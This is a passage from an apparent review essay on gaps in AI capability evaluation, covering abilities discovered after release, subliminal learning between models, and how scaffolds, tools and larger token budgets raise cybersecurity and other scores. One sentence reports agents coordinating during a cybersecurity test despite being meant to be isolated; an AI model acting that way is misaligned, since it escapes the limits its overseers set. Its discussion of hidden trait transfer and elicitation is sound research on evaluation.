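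But a list of uses differs somewhat from a list of abilities. An engine block's weight and shape don't change when somebody thinks of a new use for it, and anyone who has measured them can quickly check many suggested uses. A finished model's parameters don't change either. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and accepts up to 1,000 at a time, there are about 10^5,000 possible inputs, and its parameters already determine its response to each, apart from any random choice among likely words. The inputs are finite in number, though far too many to test. The open-endedness comes from what people and other systems do with the responses.

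Roli and colleagues also claim, much more controversially, that algorithms can never discover new uses. They argue that only living things have goals of their own, and that a program can only work out what its designers and data have already implicitly provided. Jaeger restated the contrast in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), and the notes to a July 2026 interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, still list the ability to judge which problems are relevant as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI. A commenter in the online discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* objects that a language model's parameters and the text it is working on already give it the internal history that Roli and colleagues say algorithms lack.

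Who is right matters little for the coverage gap. Roli and colleagues accept that programs can explore vast spaces of combinations and surprise observers who lack the information or computing power to follow them. A model's behaviour could therefore be fully determined and still be unknown to its evaluators. Users could also invent new uses, even if models never could.

### One behaviour under many descriptions

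Roli and colleagues point out that how one divides a car into parts depends on what one thinks it is for. No single division is correct for every purpose. Someone explaining how the car carries passengers will talk about the engine and wheels, while someone who wants to fry eggs on it will care mainly about which surfaces get hot.

If a model translates a French employment contract into English, one could credit it with a single ability, translation, or with separate abilities to read French, understand employment law and draft legal English. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a definition by Harding and Sharadin, on which a system has a capability to do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". This test is useful once somebody has chosen an X, but it does not determine how broad X should be. A list could have one entry for "adding whole numbers"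 or a separate entry for every number of digits, in which case it would never end.

Researchers divide abilities into skills in ways that suit their work. Yu and colleagues discarded skills that were hard to combine with others or too specialised to fit many topics. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) uses algorithmic tasks because they break down into clearly defined skills. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) excludes dimensions on which its raters did not reliably agree. These choices are reasonable, but a specialised or hard-to-rate skill may still matter to safety.

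Nobody can say what percentage of a model's abilities the existing tests cover without first choosing a way to count abilities. Ganguli and colleagues' suggestion that developers may be unaware of most of what a model can do has the same problem, because "most" also depends on how abilities are counted. The way of counting does not change what the model can do, though. If it can write a program that breaks into a hospital's computers, it can do so whether evaluators list this under programming, list it under cybersecurity or leave it off their lists.

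### Whether human abilities set a limit

Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, gives a reason to think the list is limited. A model that learns to predict human writing acquires whatever abilities help it to understand that writing. Human abilities should be enough for this, because humans produced the writing and their minds shaped the language. Nolfi therefore hypothesizes that such models acquire only abilities that the writers had, and no "alien" ones unknown to humankind. He says this would not rule out superhuman performance, since a model can combine the knowledge of many people and process long texts without forgetting. Nor, he says, would it settle the question of safety.

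One weakness is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A scientist can copy a measurement from an instrument, but a model predicting that number would have to work out the result of the experiment. Training a model to predict text therefore rewards some abilities that the writer did not need, though models don't necessarily acquire them.

Developers now also train language models by trial and reward. Nolfi explicitly excluded systems that learn this way, and gave the example of AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself and found strategies unknown to humans. He contrasted it with language models, which he could then describe as passively exposed to text. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model attempts problems whose answers software can check, and training makes the successful approaches more likely.

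According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), researchers still disagree about whether reward training teaches new abilities, because models without it catch up if they are allowed enough attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will solve it at least once in 256 attempts about 92% of the time. If training raises the chance per attempt to 60%, one could argue that the model was already able to solve the problem. But on Harding and Sharadin's definition, which requires reliable success, the model has gained an ability, and a user who asks only once will see a large difference.

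Reward training may also do more than make existing solutions reliable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reward training, by making a model better at simple steps, can produce complex chains of reasoning that the original model lacked. This is plausible because if the chance of getting each step right rises from 60% to 95%, the chance of completing a ten-step task rises from 0.6% to 60%. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems, in which the second required the answer to the first, and accuracy also improved on chains of three.

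Developers may not know every ability they have rewarded, because training for one task can produce abilities it did not target. Nolfi's own examples include robots that began to communicate when researchers selected them only for foraging, and a robotic hand that learned to rotate and shift objects in general while training to solve a Rubik's cube. His limit is therefore a reasonable conjecture about the first stage of training, but a much weaker one about current models. Even if it held completely, it would not give us a complete list of AI abilities, because nobody has a complete list of human abilities.

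### Shorter lists

Evaluators might not need to list every ability if a few underlying dimensions account for most differences in performance. Similarly, three coordinates can locate any point in a room, even though nobody could list all the points. The general ability scales of Zhou and colleagues work roughly this way, but an evaluator still has to supply the tasks.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* explains that a system's results on such scales can reveal its profile of relative strengths and weaknesses, but cannot determine its overall level without a further assumption. The paper therefore gives all systems the same baseline and warns that this limits how one should interpret their overall levels. A profile may thus be a better guide to what a system does best than to whether it is good enough at anything to be dangerous.

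For safety, a list of dangerous abilities would be enough and much easier to write than a complete one, but it could still miss some, because whether an ability is dangerous depends on how people use it and what they combine it with. The list would be easier to write because there are far fewer kinds of serious harm than kinds of task, and safety engineers have methods for working backwards from harms to their causes. When Ganguli and colleagues had language models predict whether defendants would reoffend, they used records from Broward County, Florida, that journalists had already used to expose racial bias in another algorithm. A list that began with weapons and cyberattacks could easily have missed this ability, since the task only requires reading a short description and making a guess.

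### Which kind of open list matters

A list of abilities can be open in the sense of being infinite and still contain no unknown unknowns. A list that included addition problems of every length would be infinite, but a single rule generates all of those entries, and an evaluator who understood the rule would not find the millionth surprising.

A list of abilities can also be finite but partly unknown. Suppose everyone agreed to describe abilities at the level of "diagnosing plant diseases" or "locating photographs". A model might have only 20,000 such abilities, but if evaluators had thought of only 15,000, they would have no tests for the other 5,000 and no reason to write any.

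Finally, evaluators may know the broad categories of AI abilities but not every ability within them. They might list "cyberattacks" without knowing every method of attack a model could carry out. This is more manageable because they know which experts to hire and where to spend their time, but they could still miss something serious within a familiar category.

The coverage argument works even if the list of abilities is finite. If evaluators know only the broad categories, models can still have important abilities that no test tracks. The stronger claim, that models may have whole categories of ability that nobody has thought to test, requires some of the categories themselves to be unknown. The arguments from combination, use and description show that it is very hard to prove any set of categories complete, but they do not show that an important category is missing today.

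## Cases of abilities noticed only after training or release

Researchers and users have several times found that a finished model could do something nobody had publicly measured, and some of them then tested how well the model did it.

### Predicting reoffending and film ratings

Ganguli and colleagues deliberately looked for an untested ability in their experiment on reoffending. They used Anthropic's language models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, and records of more than 7,000 defendants. The records included whether each person reoffended and a risk score from COMPAS, a proprietary algorithm that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime within two years.

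The researchers borrowed their prompt from an earlier experiment in which people with little or no experience of criminal justice had done the same prediction task. The prompt contained a few sentences on a defendant's sex, age, charge and criminal record, followed by the question of whether this person would commit another crime within two years. Before each question, the researchers included 50 examples with the right answers, less than 1% of the data. They used the probability the model gave to "Yes", relative to "No", as its prediction.

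Accuracy in predicting reoffending rose with model size, and the largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants 1.92 times as often as white ones. For the largest language model, the ratio was 1.5 when the prompt left out race and 2.21 when it mentioned race. Ganguli and colleagues warn that such datasets contain measurement errors, and they think nobody should use language models for this purpose. A score of 63% is not impressive, but nobody had built these models to assess defendants, and the usual benchmarks would not have shown that they could do it at all.

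The second experiment used a million ratings that about 6,000 people gave to about 4,000 films, on a scale from 1 to 5. The prompt stated a person's age, gender and occupation and listed films the person had already rated. The model then had to predict the person's rating of another film. The measure was the root mean square error, roughly the typical size of a mistake in rating points.

| Method | Error |
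|---|---|
| Random guessing | 1.91 |
| Smallest language model | 1.06 |
| Average rating of each film | 0.98 |
| Largest language model | 0.94 |
| Best specialised system | 0.82 |

The error fell smoothly as the models grew. Ganguli and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need about 800 trillion parameters, over 15,000 times as many as their largest model had, to match the specialised system. They concluded that companies were unlikely to use language models in this way for several years. This ability was already partly tracked, because BIG-bench had a multiple-choice task on film recommendation, but that task did not allow a direct comparison with the systems that companies use.

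### New ways of asking

*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) describes two abilities that set GPT-3 apart from earlier models and were discovered late. One is few-shot learning, in which a model learns a new task from a handful of examples in the prompt. OpenAI appears to have discovered how well this worked on practical tasks only after training GPT-3. The other is chain-of-thought reasoning, which was discovered several months after the model became widely available. Bowman cites academic papers on it from 2021 onwards, but also a survey by the writer Gwern Branwen that includes unpublished reports, so users may well have noticed it before researchers published anything.

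Chain-of-thought reasoning differs from the prediction of reoffending because benchmarks already tracked the kinds of task it helps with, such as mathematics. As with the early MATH results, the scores were accurate for the prompts in use but understated what the models could do. Researchers can therefore name a kind of ability, test it and publish its trend line while still missing part of it.

### Chess

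For most of 2023, ChatGPT was known for playing chess badly. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes a genre of online video in which the chatbot makes illegal moves, but argues that with the right prompt ChatGPT played at a rating of around 1000. Slatton (2023) had given GPT-4 descriptions of the board and had it reason step by step, but it still lost badly to a chess engine that looked only one move ahead. He reported that GPT could not play chess.

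On 18 September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues text rather than holding a conversation. The same day Slatton announced that it played chess at a rating of around 1800. It beat the engine Stockfish at a level he put at 1700, lost respectably at 2000, and never attempted an illegal move. *Debunking the Chessboard* later estimated its rating at about 1750 from hundreds of games against engines.

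These are Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the share of points that each will win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating)/400))

A player rated 1750 should take about 99% of the points against one rated 1000. The gap between the new model's rating and the earlier estimate for ChatGPT was very large, even allowing for error in both figures.

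In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) wrote that until that week, the designers of any machine learning system that was good at chess had to tell it about the board, the pieces and the aim of the game, then train it by having it play against itself. Chess engines had long been far stronger than a rating of 1800, so the only news was that a general language model could play a decent game.

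The ability did not simply come with newer or larger models. The blogger Dynomight later set 13 language models against Stockfish at its lowest difficulty, and only GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played well. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) called it the one surprise in otherwise predictable results. Dynomight proposed four explanations, which *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess* lists:

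- Large models learn chess in pre-training, but training them to follow instructions destroys the ability.
- OpenAI trained this model on more chess games.
- Some detail of the model's architecture matters.
- Different types of training data compete with each other.

Willison (2024) found a December 2023 OpenAI paper which states that the chess games in GPT-4's pre-training data were all between players rated 1800 or higher. Someone at OpenAI had evidently thought about chess before training GPT-4. It is only a guess that the company used similar data for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, but if it did, that model's chess skill may have surprised the public far more than it surprised OpenAI.

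### Personal details in ordinary writing

About seven months after GPT-4's release, *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested what language models could work out about a stranger from text they had never seen. For example, if someone complains online about an intersection where they always have to wait for a hook turn, GPT-4 can deduce that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. Earlier privacy research had concentrated on whether models repeat personal information from their training data.

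The researchers collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and spent about 112 hours labelling the writers' age, sex, location, income and four other attributes. They then gave the comments to nine language models. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%). The researchers estimated that a model did the work in 1/240 of the time people needed and at 1/100 of the cost.

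Existing safeguards did little to prevent models from inferring personal details from comments. After a commercial tool had removed every location it could detect, GPT-4 still identified the writer's location about 55% of the time, compared with 86% before the removal. Meta's models refused none of the requests. Google's refused 10.7%, the highest share, but many of those refusals involved comments on sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a different filter.

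The researchers used their own judgements as the right answers. They chose forums where people were likely to reveal such details, and left out labels about which they were less than "quite certain". The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers about fairly revealing profiles, and it would probably do worse on a random person's comments.

The ability was already known. Since 2013 an annual competition had asked computer scientists to infer authors' characteristics, usually gender and age, from their writing, and an early study of GPT-4 had acknowledged the threat to privacy. But Staab and colleagues knew of no study that had measured the ability in pre-trained language models, and they say that work on making models safe had not considered it. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, objects that the risk is not unique to language models,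 since people can make the same inferences more slowly. That is true of any one profile, but a model makes the inferences at a hundredth of the cost, so someone could use it to profile thousands of people. Researchers now have a name for the ability and a method for testing it, and *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) extends this kind of test to the outputs of a newer system.

### Effects involving more than one model

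Developers often train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up traits that have no visible connection to the text it learns from. They called this subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they told a teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers developed the same preference (described in Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*).

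Skills can pass between models in the same way as a fondness for owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer general instructions unrelated to counting. They removed anything that mentioned letter counting or spelling and trained a student model on the remaining 11,000 answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. A second student, trained on answers to the same instructions from a model without the special training, scored 26.6%. When the researchers trained only the attention layers of the teacher and student, the student reached 59.8%.

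Dubiński and colleagues also tested a skill that the student could not already have had, predicting the outputs of a small neural network filled with random numbers. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. The student learned the skill only when it was trained on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. A student trained on the teacher's text alone did no better than always guessing the average.

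A developer who read through the 11,000 answers would have found nothing about letters, and would have had little reason to test letter counting again. However, the effect may be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that, in the open models tested, the effect depended on LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added parameters, and disappeared when all of a model's parameters were trained. It also depended on context. One student started out naming wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training, it named them in up to 97.9% when the test began with the same standard instructions as its training, and in at most 13.3% without those instructions.

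Blank and colleagues have since found a way to predict which preferences will spread. Telling a model to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, and training on the numbers shifts the student in a similar one. The researchers applied the shift directly to an untrained model for each of 16 animals. For four of them, the shift did not affect the model's preferences, and the student did not learn the preference either. The method is useful for forecasting, but it became possible only after somebody had discovered the effect.

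Many models can also interact in ways that a test doesn't cover. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had coordinated with each other during a cybersecurity test the month before, although they were supposed to be isolated. The test was not built to measure coordination on that scale.

### Unforeseen or merely untested

A sceptic could object that somebody had predicted many of these surprises. Nolfi writes that no one had imagined the range of abilities language models would acquire, but one of his own examples suggests that this claim is too strong. GPT-4 solved 95% of a set of 40 false-belief tasks, which test whether a person understands that someone else can be mistaken. Psychologists had named this ability and tested humans for it long before anyone gave the tests to a language model.

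An ability is untested if the developer has not measured it, and unforeseen if nobody had thought a model might have it. In most of these cases, someone had clearly thought of the ability beforehand.

| Ability or effect | What existed beforehand | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting reoffending | A public dataset and an experiment on people | A trial with language models |
| Predicting film ratings | A standard dataset and a multiple-choice task | A comparison with specialised systems |
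| Step-by-step reasoning | Mathematics benchmarks | Prompts that asked for the working |
| Chess | Ratings, engines and, for GPT-4, selected training games | A published rating for the model |
| Inferring personal details | An annual competition and at least one warning | A broad test of language models |
| Passing on skills through unrelated text | No test in use | The idea that it could happen |

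Subliminal learning is the best candidate for an effect that nobody foresaw, though we can't be sure without checking everything anyone had written or said on the subject. Whether an ability was foreseen also depends on how the ability is described. Everybody knew that computers could play chess, but far fewer people would have predicted that a program trained to continue text would play at an Elo rating of 1800 while better-known related models could barely finish a game.

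A correct prediction is also much easier to pick out afterwards. If commentators make a thousand guesses about what models will be able to do and five come true, anyone can later find the five, but an evaluator working beforehand would have a thousand to choose from. Testing a guess on a finished model often takes little effort, though, so the objection suggests a practical remedy. A developer could give each new model the tests, games and datasets that already exist for people and specialised software. With suitable prompts, this would probably have revealed four of the six entries in the table, all except step-by-step reasoning and subliminal learning.

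A developer that releases a model without knowing it can profile strangers faces the same problem whether or not an academic has already warned of that ability. Untested abilities are therefore enough to prove that the coverage gap exists, but they are much weaker evidence that models have abilities nobody has thought of.

### Why case reports give no rate

It would be useful to know what proportion of a model's abilities evaluators miss. Even if everyone agreed on how to count abilities, case reports could not supply the figure. Let s be the number of surprises that people have reported, f the number of abilities that evaluators foresaw and tested, and u the number that are still unnoticed. The share that evaluators missed is then

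(s + u) / (f + s + u)

Case reports give only the number of abilities that surprised evaluators, which isn't enough to work out what share of all abilities they missed. Ten surprises could mean that evaluators missed about 1%, if they foresaw 1,000 abilities and none remain unnoticed, or about 85%, if they foresaw 20 and another 100 remain unnoticed.

The reported cases are not a random sample of the abilities that surprised researchers. Ganguli and colleagues chose the example of predicting reoffending because it was such a questionable use of a language model and would illustrate their thesis clearly. Abilities with an obvious scoring rule are also easier to report convincingly. Ganguli and colleagues published more than 3,000 imitation poems by a language model and found some of them impressive, but could offer no formal evaluation. They expect such abilities to be hard to study systematically.

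Timing also distorts the record. Slatton noticed the chess ability on the day of release, while GPT-4 had been available for months before Staab and colleagues published their results. These models are too recent for anyone to have reported an ability that takes ten years to notice, so the known delays probably make discovery look faster than it is. But most of these cases involve models from 2023 or earlier, and if testing is now broader, they overstate how much developers miss today.

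Several of the abilities were also modest when researchers measured them. Anthropic's largest model was slightly worse than COMPAS at predicting reoffending and clearly worse than specialised software at predicting film ratings, and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct would lose to any serious chess engine. The main exception is inferring personal details, which GPT-4 did almost as well as the human labellers and at far lower cost. These cases show that models can do more kinds of things than their developers had tested, but they give little reason to think that the untested abilities are usually strong.

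Reports that a model cannot do something are even harder to interpret. Slatton's first tests of GPT-4 were reasonable, but they led him to conclude that GPT could not play chess, and he changed his mind after trying a different model. A failed attempt shows only that one model did not succeed with one prompt, and somebody else may succeed later with a better prompt.

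## Experiments that improve a finished model with prompts, tools and further training

Every test of a finished model measures the model together with a prompt, a set of tools, a limit on how much it may write and a rule for picking its final answer. Improving these can raise the score without changing the model's parameters, as step-by-step prompting did in mathematics.

Elicitation is evaluators' term for getting a model to show what it can do. A post-training enhancement is any technique applied after a model's main training that improves what it can do. Since 2023, researchers have been trying to measure how large these improvements are.

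### Enhancements measured in computing power

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic estimate of such improvements. It reviewed five types of technique. Tool enhancements teach a model to use something like a calculator or web browser. Prompting enhancements change the text the model receives. Scaffolding is software that runs a model repeatedly, stores its notes and passes information between copies of it, and developers use it to turn a model into an agent. Solution choice means generating many answers and picking one. Data enhancements supply better examples for further training.

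These techniques help with different tasks, so Davidson and colleagues converted the improvements into a common unit. Suppose a model trained with computing power C scores p on a benchmark, and that with an enhancement it scores p\*. Let C′ be the computing power needed to train a model that scores p\* without the enhancement. Then

compute-equivalent gain = C′/C

On two sets of mathematical word problems, step-by-step prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM more than scaling up to 540 billion parameters did. Google trained both versions on the same number of tokens, so the computing power used in training was proportional to the number of parameters, and the gain from prompting was equivalent to increasing that computing power roughly 9 times (540/62).

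| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Step-by-step reasoning | Above 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that explores several courses of action | Above 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
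| Solution choice | A second model that rates 100 candidate answers | Above 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | InstructGPT, trained on human demonstrations and preferences | Above 3,900 at following instructions | 0.31% | Unchanged |

The one-time cost of an enhancement was typically below 1% of the cost of training the model. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the computing power used to train GPT-4, and 0.1% of that is $50,000. Many companies and universities could therefore afford to enhance such a model even though they could never afford to train one.

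The gains are narrower than they may appear. Toolformer was no better at translation, even though one of its tools was a translation system. InstructGPT was trained to give answers people prefer, and its figure also comes from asking people which answers they preferred. It did not improve on many standard language benchmarks.

Davidson and colleagues took their results from existing papers instead of running experiments, and they say they don't have high confidence in any single estimate. The researchers who wrote those papers had an incentive to choose benchmarks that made their methods look good. The PaLM comparison probably overstates the benefit of step-by-step prompting, because Google had trained the largest version on too little data for its size, and newer models showed smaller gains. One also can't simply multiply the gains together. Step-by-step prompting and Toolformer would give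 9 × 20 = 180, but Davidson and colleagues suspect that each additional technique adds less when they all serve the same task.

### How much scaffolding adds

METR (2024) tested enhancements to GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as repairing a server, building a simple website and answering hard science questions. With a basic scaffold, GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks after pre-training alone. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, succeeded on 30%. METR then added more tools to the scaffold and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at every step. The success rate rose to 38%, but this increase was small enough that it could be due to chance.

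METR tentatively concluded that a model is hard to improve dramatically once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. But METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the untrained version, so some of the rise from 5% to 30% may reflect poor elicitation at the start. Careless scaffolding could also lower performance, since two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model.

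More recent experiments differ on how much the scaffold matters. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. On the harder questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but among Anthropic's models the strongest had the largest gap on these questions. The 28-point gap excludes runs that hit a software defect, and falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so the software's structure may not explain the whole gap. The gap for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only 6 points.

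Two scaffolds can also lead the same model to solve different problems. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five coding agents, all using GPT-4o, on 300 software faults. The best agent fixed 147 and the five together fixed 184, but only 52 were fixed by all five. An evaluator who had tried only the best agent would have missed 37 faults that GPT-4o could fix. The best agent would probably have fixed some of these if given four more attempts, because a model's answers vary from run to run.

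METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that the coding products Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models did no better than METR's scaffolds when tested with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, notes that a deliberately minimal scaffold reportedly solves about 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. Strong coding models may therefore need little help with the kind of work their developers trained them for. These results are weaker evidence about unusual tasks, for which nobody has trained the model or tuned a scaffold.

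A newer model can also improve an older one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), weaker models became much better at tasks that involve tracking who believes what when they used scaffolds written by stronger models. The better a weaker model already was, the less it gained, because it had fewer correctable mistakes left. Even thorough testing at release could not have included a scaffold written by a model that did not yet exist.

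### How much computing power adds at the time of use

A model allowed to write more can plan, check its work and recover from mistakes. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens to save money, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured what they miss as a result. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models with much larger token budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly.

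| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

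The small gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are weak evidence about the value of extra computing power, because the larger budget was less than twice the usual maximum. HealthBench is better evidence of a limit, since scores barely changed when the budget grew more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and gains varied widely between models.

The scoring was also generous. On every benchmark except HealthBench, which gave partial credit, a model succeeded if any of its submissions was right. In half the runs, the researchers also told it whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Such feedback is unrealistic for an exam but realistic for hacking, since a hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked.

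AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cybersecurity task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, this rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A forecaster who extended the trend from the smaller budget would have underestimated both the current level and the rate of progress. In AISI's separate test of simulated attacks on whole networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Raising the budget required no technical skill from the person running the model.

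Better scaffolds often use more tokens, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the scaffold's design from the effect of the extra computation. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), the scaffolds that scored higher on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, also cost more to run. The extra computation may have improved the scores, but an agent that gets further in a puzzle also has more to do, so it costs more to run.

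### Old models and weak elicitation in published research

Most people who want to know what AI can do rely on published experiments. In *Frontier Lag*, first released in May 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor checked how up to date these experiments are. They found 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, education, programming and other fields. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the strongest model in each paper with the strongest one available when the researchers probably ran their tests.

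The median paper was 10.45 points behind, or about nine months of progress at the index's recent pace. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year. In the first quarter of 2026, papers relied most often on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024.

The size of the gap depends heavily on an assumption about when researchers ran their tests. Most papers don't give the date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. But the gap stayed above zero under every assumption they tried, so the lag itself is well established.

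The papers also documented elicitation poorly. Among those whose full text was available, 21% of papers on models with a reasoning mode stated whether it was on, and 6% of papers on models that could use tools stated whether the models had any. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. To illustrate how shortcomings could add up, Gringras and Salahshoor started with a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and applied nine successive downgrades, which reduced it to 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps rest on direct measurements, and each of those also involved a switch to an older model, so the result is a rough illustration, not an estimate of how far typical papers fall short.

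Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the studies with newer models, so they can't say how many conclusions would change. They also found no clear evidence that papers with negative conclusions used weaker models than papers with positive ones. Still, outdated results can widen the coverage gap. If a paper tested an old model without tools and concluded that AI cannot diagnose a certain disease, an evaluator who reads it may leave that ability off the list for a new model that has it.

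### Higher scores and new categories of task

Most of these enhancements raise scores on tasks that already have names and tests, as larger budgets did in cybersecurity. The first results were too low, but evaluators could correct them because they knew what they were measuring.

Tools and agent software can also let a model do tasks it could not do alone. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 system that connected GPT-4 to a liquid-handling robot. Given a request to make a substance, the system could search the web for a procedure, write instructions for the robot and interpret the results, and it synthesised several chemicals. A written chemistry test could not have included this task, because a model on its own cannot handle liquids. The compute-equivalent gain is also undefined here, since no amount of extra training would let a model without equipment match the robot's performance,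 so C′ does not exist.

In another experiment, researchers gave language-model agents memories and placed them in a simulated environment. They told one agent that it wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party, and over two days the agents spread invitations, asked each other on dates and turned up together. Tests that question one model at a time do not measure this kind of coordination.

Neither category had to be an unknown unknown, since anyone could have wondered what would happen if a language model controlled a laboratory robot. But evaluators cannot test a model with equipment that nobody has built.

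### Whether future enhancements can be bounded

When a task has a test, evaluators can reasonably estimate how much later techniques might improve a model's score. They can raise the token budget until the score stops rising, try several scaffolds and look at how much similar models gained in the past. The estimate may still be wrong. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel attempted such forecasts for use in safety policies and described their work as incomplete and partly guesswork.

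Another approach is to test with a stand-in at least as dangerous as the people or model of concern. If highly skilled testers with full access cannot cause some harm with a model, ordinary users probably can't either. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that training methods or scaffolding might improve radically after the test, which would leave the stand-in less dangerous than the real threat. The method also covers only the harms the testers tried to cause.

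General weaknesses limit a wider range of abilities. An agent that loses track of its work after ten minutes will struggle to run a laboratory, a business or a fraud, whatever tools it has. A low score on long tasks is therefore evidence about many categories of ability, including some that nobody has named. This evidence was more reassuring in 2023, when METR's agents could find a password on a computer but could not create a Bitcoin wallet. Agents can now complete tasks that take people many hours, and a new tool can make a long task shorter.

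Evaluators attach conditions to their conclusions. METR had judged that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to make them dangerous through automating AI research or spreading on their own. When OpenAI produced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR concluded that this still held, partly because it saw no important change in what the model had access to or how OpenAI had trained it. Such a judgement can remain valid through many small improvements, but it no longer applies once somebody gives the model a new kind of access.

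### Safety buffers and repeated testing

Davidson and colleagues propose a safety buffer, which means introducing protective measures before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. If T is the dangerous score on a test and B is the buffer, the developer acts once the model's score S satisfies

S ≥ T − B

Suppose the dangerous score on METR's 195 tasks had been 35%. GPT-4 scored 30% in June 2023, so without a buffer its developer would have done nothing, and METR's later improvements would have taken it to 38%. A buffer of 10 points would have triggered protection at 25%. But the same buffer would have failed for GPT-4 before its further training, when it scored 5%, because that training added 25 points. A model that has had little training as an agent therefore needs a much larger buffer than one that has already had this training.

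In 2023 Anthropic built a buffer into its rules. A model passed a task if it succeeded in as few as 10% of its attempts, and it reached a danger threshold if it passed half the tasks. Larger buffers are safer but restrict more harmless models. GPT-4 took an estimated ten times as much computing power to train as GPT-3.5, so a buffer equivalent to a 20-fold increase in computing power would have required OpenAI to treat GPT-3.5 as if it were more capable than GPT-4.

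A developer also cannot set a buffer for an ability that has no test, because there is no threshold to lower. The case for repeated testing is strongest for these abilities, because evaluators can see new tools and agents once they exist, and each one suggests tasks that they could not have tried before. The obvious times to test again are when a model gains access to new equipment or software, when a much better scaffold appears, and when running a model becomes cheap enough for ordinary users to afford larger budgets. Evaluators would need to write new tasks each time, since the old ones would show only how much the old scores had improved.

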